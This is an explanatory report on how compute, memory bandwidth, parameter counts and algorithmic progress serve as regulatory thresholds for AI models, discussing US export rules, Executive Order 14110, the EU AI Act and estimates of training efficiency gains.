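US export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16-bit precision (989 × 16) and 8-bit precision (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it is faster at low precision.

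Total processing performance does not account for memory. The H100 and H200 use the same processor die, so their total processing performance is the same, and both exceeded the export thresholds by almost ten times when IFP, a Washington think tank, compared them. But the H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That makes the H200 considerably better at running models.

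The H20, which Nvidia designed to sell in China under the export rules, is a more extreme case. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so its total processing performance is about a seventh of the H100's. But its memory bandwidth is about 4 terabytes per second, which is higher than the H100's.

Memory bandwidth matters because a chip has to read all of a model's active parameters to generate each token. If a model has 50 billion parameters, all active, that fill 50 gigabytes, the H100 can read them 67 times a second and the H20 80 times. The H20 therefore generates text for a single user about 20% faster if memory bandwidth is the only constraint. For each token, the H20 takes 12.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and only about a third of a millisecond to do the arithmetic.

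A chip can also serve many users each time it reads the model from memory, which reduces the reading per user but increases the arithmetic per reading. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 when each serves more than about 44 users at a time. Real systems are more complicated, partly because the chip also has to store and read each user's conversation, but the H20 is clearly worth more than a seventh of an H100 for some kinds of inference. It would also be more useful for RL than you would expect from its arithmetic speed, because models generate a lot of text during RL.

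Growth rates depend on the measure too. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) compares chips using an index that includes memory and the speed of communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies that index to chip sales. The capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

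US regulators have started to take memory into account. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider certain exports to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but the B200 fails both because its total processing performance is about 36,000 and its bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second.

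### Thresholds for clusters

A government can also regulate the computing cluster instead of the model. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition distinguished machines that could work together on one model from a building full of unconnected servers. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the speed as "10^20 FLOPs", omitting "per second". That would make it a total number of operations, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day.

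The order didn't specify a number format, so its threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s by their 16-bit speed or 51,000 by their 8-bit speed. In August 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's data had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, which exceeded the threshold only by the 8-bit measure. Today, 20,000 B200s would reach 10^20 8-bit operations per second on about 42 MW, and Colossus 2 runs at 22 times that speed. If the order were still in force, its threshold would apply to many ordinary AI data centres, although few sites could have met it in 2023.

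A cluster threshold can also miss a large training run, because it is based on computing speed rather than total compute. At 35% utilization, a cluster just below 10^20 FLOP/s could train a 10^26 FLOP model in 33 days. About 37,000 H100s, which are below the threshold in either format, could do it in 90 days.

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Companies usually put the chips close together because they have to exchange results constantly. But researchers have found methods, such as Google's DiPaCo, that let distant groups of chips train a model while communicating less often. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build data centres of several gigawatts first.

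A run on that scale wouldn't escape the old US threshold, because each site would exceed it many times over, but a smaller run could. If the owner of the 714,000 H100s in the 1 GW example divided them equally among eight sites, each site would fall below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. Part of the order applied the 10^26 threshold only to models trained in a single data centre that met the cluster definition, so splitting a run could have avoided that provision as well. California's SB 1047 would have closed this loophole by using the same figures for speed and networking without requiring the machines to be in one data centre.

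Without such a rule, regulators would need to notice that several sites were working on the same model. Power use can reveal a large cluster, but it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but its accuracy drops when a developer uses several cloud providers. Researchers also haven't systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work. One proposal would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. A customer could still avoid the warning by renting from several providers, unless the providers shared their records.

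## Parameter count as a stand-in for capability or risk

Outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute, but they can count its parameters exactly if the developer releases the weights. Lawmakers in the US and the EU wrote parameter counts into their AI rules alongside compute.

### Parameter counts in law

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that, among other things, "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify so that it could. A model had to meet every condition, so one with 8 billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition even if it excelled at such tasks. President Trump revoked the order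 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The EU AI Act mentions parameters in its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, and in an annex. Under Recital 98, "models with at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data "should be considered to display significant generality". The European Commission translated this into a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, because compute combines model size and data size in one number.

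The Commission chose that figure by looking at eight models, among which size and compute are only loosely related. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion. The larger model meets the recital's size condition but not the compute threshold, while the smaller one meets only the compute threshold. Neither result is final, because the Commission allows exceptions in both directions.

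Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether to put a model in the highest-risk class on grounds other than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The first item, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, is "the number of parameters of the model". It gives no figure and doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. Under Recital 111, the act's thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. Parameter count would have come fairly close to meeting that standard in 2021.

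### Gopher and Chinchilla

Parameter count used to be a reasonable measure because developers trained most large models on similar amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (6ND), so if the number of tokens is constant, parameter count and compute rank models in the same order.

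Research had encouraged this. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule regardless of how much data a model got, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was.

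One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, and N (parameters) and D (tokens) are the same as in 6ND. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. Adding parameters reduces only the middle term, so a huge model trained on too little text still has a large last term.

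The three methods in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" implied that the best model for Gopher's compute would have about 40 to 70 billion parameters. The paper tested this by training Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
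| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two compute budgets as equal, based on their figure of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the method for updating the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of data slightly, so the extra training tokens may not explain the whole gain. Still, a legal threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher and exempted Chinchilla, the stronger model. A compute threshold would have been better because it would have treated them about the same, but it would not have reflected Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead on MMLU.

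Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, and developers have since used far more. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the right amount of training compute for a model with 1 billion parameters was 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The Commission's threshold, which is meant to represent a typical model of that size, is about 800 times higher. The 600-million-parameter model on the Commission's list used 60,000 tokens per parameter. Training a small model on that much data produces a model that takes little compute to run, though a larger model trained on fewer tokens would reach a lower loss with the same training compute.

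### Mixture-of-experts models

The formula above is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts in nearly every layer. The router picks eight, and one more expert processes every token. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for each token, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

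Using active parameters, its pretraining compute was:

6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Using total parameters by mistake gives:

6 × (1.04 × 10^12) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The correct figure is less than a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, while the wrong one is just under California's 10^26. As with DeepSeek-V3, the mistake puts the model over the EU threshold. It would do the same to SK Telecom's A.X K2, which has 688 billion total parameters, 33 billion active ones and about 8.5 trillion training tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

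Even "larger" is ambiguous for these models. Kimi K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 12% fewer active ones. The US order's phrase "contains at least tens of billions" suggests total parameters, and counting active ones instead could have changed which models qualified. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that easily qualifies with 250 billion total parameters but arguably doesn't with 15 billion active ones.

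The inactive parameters also improve performance. In small-scale experiments, Moonshot kept the number of active parameters fixed and varied the number of experts. Models with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as models with 384 to reach the same loss. Because six times as many experts reduced the compute needed by much less than a factor of six, the total parameter count overstates the benefit of the extra experts, while the active count leaves it out.

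### Capability per parameter

Small models have improved quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures the improvement as "capability density", which is the size a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match a model's score, divided by that model's actual size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3. To estimate the reference size, the researchers first trained small models, with up to 0.8 billion parameters, and estimated how loss on benchmark answers falls as size and data increase. They then used stronger open models to estimate which score goes with each loss.

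Xiao and colleagues tested 29 open models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Density was below 0.1 for Meta's Llama 1 in February 2023 and reached about 3 for the best small models of 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

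Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so developers made smaller models more capable partly by using more compute per parameter. The rise therefore doesn't mean that training became 11 times cheaper. The trend also follows only the densest models at each date, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have seen test questions during training. Some of the researchers work at ModelBest, a company behind the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study.

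Bojie Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the law holds for skills but not for facts. Better training can fit reasoning into fewer parameters, but a model has to store each arbitrary fact separately. A university's founding year takes about 9 bits to store if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, and earlier research found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

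Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from easy to extremely obscure, and calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among models of the same size, scores rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month of later release, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts a rise of 1.29 points. Li dropped questions that a weaker benchmark model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes scores appear to track size more closely than they do.

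For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, while active parameters explained 41%. Active parameters are the better measure for estimating training compute.

Li accepts that small models have caught up on reasoning, citing a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard benchmarks. A tenfold reduction in about three years implies a doubling time of around 11 months. At the densing law's 3.5 months, a model with about 60 million parameters should have been enough. The comparison is rough, because the newer model might outperform the older one, but it is a good reason not to extend the densing law far beyond 2025.

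### What parameter count does predict

Parameter count is a good guide to how much memory a model needs. Each parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format and half a byte in a 4-bit format. A mixture-of-experts model normally has to keep all its experts in memory, since the next token could need any of them. The table counts two arithmetic operations per active parameter.

| Model | Memory at 16-bit | Memory at 4-bit | FLOP per token |
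|---|---|---|---|
| A dense model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 14 billion |
| Chinchilla | 140 GB | 35 GB | 140 billion |
| Gopher | 560 GB | 140 GB | 560 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2,080 GB | 520 GB | 65 billion |

Kimi K2 needs almost four times as much memory as Gopher but does about a ninth of the arithmetic per token. Even at 4-bit precision, its parameters would fill six and a half 80 GB H100s. The 7-billion-parameter model would fit on an ordinary laptop.

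Serving cost depends on both columns and on factors outside the table. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 half as many attention heads (the units that carry out attention) as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the number of heads in K2 would have increased its inference compute by 83% at 128,000 tokens of text, but would have added little to its total parameter count. Better serving software also lowers costs. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, faster than density alone would explain.

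Modifying a model takes more memory than running it. Fine-tuning all the parameters with standard methods takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores the changes it is calculating and a running record of earlier ones. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 GB, which fits on two H100s, while Kimi K2 needs nearly 17,000 GB, or more than 200 H100s. Other methods use less memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on, but the frozen parameters still have to fit in memory.

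### Why small models matter for some risks

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can fine-tune away the model's safety training. Someone who wants to run a model as large as Kimi K2 probably has to buy or rent a server with several expensive chips, and if they rent, the cloud company could notice suspicious use. Someone can run a small model on a laptop without involving anyone else. The smaller of two equally capable open-weight models is therefore harder to control, but it is the one that a minimum parameter count would exempt.

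How much this matters depends on the harm. A scammer sending millions of personalised messages needs a model that writes convincingly and costs little to run, and a small one may be enough. Small models are less useful for tasks that require obscure knowledge, if Li's results are right. A user can partly make up for this by giving the model documents or a search tool, so the limitation offers more protection when the information isn't public. Training small models on the outputs of larger ones also helps them catch up on skills.

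In its review under the 2023 order, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence about the added risks of open-weight dual-use foundation models to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and keep the option of restricting them later. The review used the order's definition of dual-use foundation models, which excluded models with fewer than "tens of billions" of parameters.

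A compute threshold doesn't cover small models either, which is one reason the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues against relying on such thresholds. A dense model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as many as any language model on the Commission's list was trained on. The Commission could still use Annex XIII to put a small model in the highest-risk class, but it would then have to treat a low parameter count as a reason for concern, because more people can run a small model.

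## Algorithmic progress: why the same FLOP buys more each year

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less arithmetic. They redesign the network, clean up the training data or change how the software adjusts the parameters. Researchers call all of this algorithmic progress, even when the improvement comes from the data. As a result, a developer who stays just under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP can train a better model every year.

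### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose that an old training method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain pretraining loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^23. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4:

compute-equivalent gain = FLOP needed with the old method ÷ FLOP needed with the new method

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

If a developer uses the full 10^24 FLOP with the new method, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which means it should perform as well as a model trained with that much compute using the old method. The chips did only 10^24 operations, so comparing effective compute with a legal threshold that counts operations is a unit error.

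An effective compute figure means little without a base year and a measure of performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that the gain from methods that spread across the industry between early 2023 and late 2024 was 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 11 on a set of difficult maths problems.

### Where the threefold estimate comes from

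The simplest way to measure progress is to pick a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so the result is noisy. The alternative is to fit a formula to hundreds of models at once.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on another standard collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let both parameters (N) and training tokens (D) become more productive over time:

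L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is years since the base year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. In the preferred fit that factor was about 2.7, so the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. People usually round this to threefold a year.

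The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large between any two models in their data.

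The estimate's main weakness is that developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers also choose their budgets partly according to how good their methods are. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the formula attributes gains from methods to data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if companies with poor methods compensate by using more data.

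Whitfill suspects the error could be large. The exponent β, which describes how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Dividing both a and b by nine would reduce the estimate from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the size of the models in their data.

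### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change the method and keep everything else the same. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with known innovations. In a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. These experiments, called ablations, show how much extra compute the model needs without each improvement.

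Most of the components were worth less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type many language models used before the transformer appeared in 2017. All the separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers would raise the 7.9 to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

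This may be because some gains grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak transformer and 29 times as much to match a stronger one. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 trailed the modern version by about the same factor at every size, so those improvements seem to be worth roughly the same at any scale.

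Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also matters more at scale, because the two rules recommend similar sizes at small compute budgets but diverge as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute levels.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
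| Kaplan's model sizes to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything that doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each one's share of the total has to be calculated from logarithms. The reconstructed total is a 3,360-fold gain, about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated. The real gap is probably wider, because the reconstructed gain covers 2012 to 2023 while theirs starts in 2014. For a developer using only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law.

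These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 level, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the total. An earlier version of the work put the total at 6,930, a figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

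The finding that the largest gains depend on scale has more support than the exact total. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) found that improvements that work at any scale gave gains of up to 3.5-fold, and that the most valuable ones needed a lot of compute. Scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. They counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

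### Why there is no single annual rate

A gain that depends on scale can look like steady progress even without new inventions. Suppose a method's advantage over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.35, where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the advantage by about 2.2. Compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so a developer who kept up with that growth would see the advantage from this one method rise by about 60% a year. A developer with a fixed compute budget would see no further gain after adopting the method.

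The measured rate of progress also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. "Threefold a year" therefore describes the gains that developers made over the methods of the early 2010s while rapidly increasing their compute. It is not an estimate of how quickly someone with a fixed budget will improve from now on.

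*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stops growing in this model, capabilities eventually stop improving too, however good the methods get. But the paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large amounts of compute because compute was growing. If so, they might find different methods if compute were capped.

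### Estimates from benchmarks

Some researchers measure progress with test scores instead of pretraining loss, which lets them include some of the gains from later training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Their method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that capability depends on compute as follows:

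capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but not in training method, and the paper had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta. With k fixed, the paper measures how fast b rose among the most capable models and converts that rise into a saving in compute.

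| Model family used to find k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Averaging k across the families gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. The LLaMA 3.1 estimate is much higher because its k is small, which attributes less of the improvement in capability to compute and more to better methods. Each family has only four models, and the researchers couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed. They also assumed that k is constant, so a year's progress is worth the same factor at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict this assumption. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges the problem but says there was too little data to test the assumption.

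The estimates published in 2026 haven't settled the matter. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found a 7.5-fold shared gain on MMLU-Pro, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Efficiency also varied widely among models released at about the same time. The most efficient developer got as much out of each FLOP as small developers got out of 60. Within a single company, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Across the whole sample, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores.

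Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment instead. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP using combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold you get by multiplying the two gains. Patel and Han think larger models would benefit more from the new recipes, many of which exist to make large training runs possible, and perhaps less from carefully filtered data.

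At the other extreme, Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each level on an index of ten benchmarks between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only a few weeks of data. A commenter noted that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

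| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pretraining innovations, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, methods shared by all developers | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold |
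| Scher | Cheapest model at each level of an index, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The low estimates come from small experiments or from pretraining alone. The high ones include some gains from later training and from smaller models that learned from larger ones. Anson Ho, lead author of both Ho papers, wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter that the best guess for all training was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

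*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that almost match: Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold figure from research on prices. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the threefold figure is based on what users pay to run a model, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and the cost of running a model can fall without any change in the cost of training it. Unadjusted prices are an even worse guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed capability, which reflect hardware and pricing decisions as well as better methods.

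### How a fixed threshold erodes

If a capability needs 10^25 FLOP today and methods improve by a factor of g each year, it will need 10^25 ÷ g^t FLOP after t years. The table shows the FLOP needed after three years and the number of H100s that could do the training in 90 days at 35% utilization.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
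|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 3,700 | Never |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 460 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 140 | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 8 × 10^22 | 30 | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 4 | 1 year |

If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the capability would soon take less compute than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. At fivefold a year, the compute needed would fall below even the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to cut a compute threshold by two-thirds every year at the threefold rate, or by four-fifths at the fivefold rate.

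They wouldn't know which rate to use. The two ends of Ho and colleagues' 2024 interval give 3.9 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, a 45-fold range, and the interval doesn't account for doubts about the method itself.

An estimate based on frontier models includes scale-dependent gains, which developers got only because their budgets were growing. Those gains don't help someone who has to stay under a fixed limit. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 for developers at the frontier, but every 13 months for anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The slower rate is about 1.9-fold a year, and nearly all of that gain came from the original switch to transformers. If this is right, a hard cap on training runs would remain effective for longer than the threefold figure implies.

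Direct comparisons of finished models are less encouraging for a compute cap. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. When they included smaller developers, it fell 8,000-fold. The first models to reach this low score used only about 10^23 FLOP, and some later ones may have learned from larger models or trained specifically for such tests. Still, a regulator worried about what people can build under a threshold should care about the total fall in compute, whatever caused it.

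### Cheaper access and better frontier models

Better methods let small developers catch up with old models (the access effect) and large developers build better new ones (the performance effect). Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use these terms in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Tucker and colleagues (2020) had already made the same distinction for methods that need less data, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

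The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. But the developers with the most compute can use the same improvements. If three developers have fixed budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the second can match the first's original model after 2.1 years and the third can match it after 4.2. By then the first developer's effective compute has grown to 10^28 FLOP, still 10 times the second's and 100 times the third's.

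Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest developers and then spread. But if a task has a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and the others catch up, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, which slows the spread. Their lead may not help them protect anyone if the capability favours attackers, as it might in biology.

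Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute and find that better methods matter much more for small models that reach an older standard. Compute is therefore a better guide to who will reach a new capability first than to who can reproduce an old one.

A compute threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise with the leading developers' compute budgets. Those budgets have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP, methods improve threefold a year and budgets keep growing fivefold, then after three years the first should be 27 times lower, at 3.7 × 10^23, and the second 125 times higher, at 1.25 × 10^27.

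The falling threshold covers more and more developers, including universities and start-ups whose models are far behind the frontier. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. The rising threshold stays focused on a few companies, but it stops covering models with a given capability just as more people become able to build them. It can also miss a leading developer that is unusually efficient. Anthropic, for example, says that some of its frontier models from 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

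Pilz and colleagues recommend separate policies for the two effects. Governments would oversee the largest developers to find dangerous capabilities early, then use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare defences, such as tools that find and fix software flaws. A faster access effect leaves them less time to prepare.

### Does it take large amounts of compute to find better methods?

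Defenders of compute limits can reply that researchers need compute to discover new methods, so a limit would also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

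Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. One H100 could do the same arithmetic in about 32 hours at 35% utilization. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and only required a quick test on suitable hardware. If regulators had limited researchers to the total compute used to train GPT-2, or to the speed of eight H100s, about half of the 36 would still have been possible.

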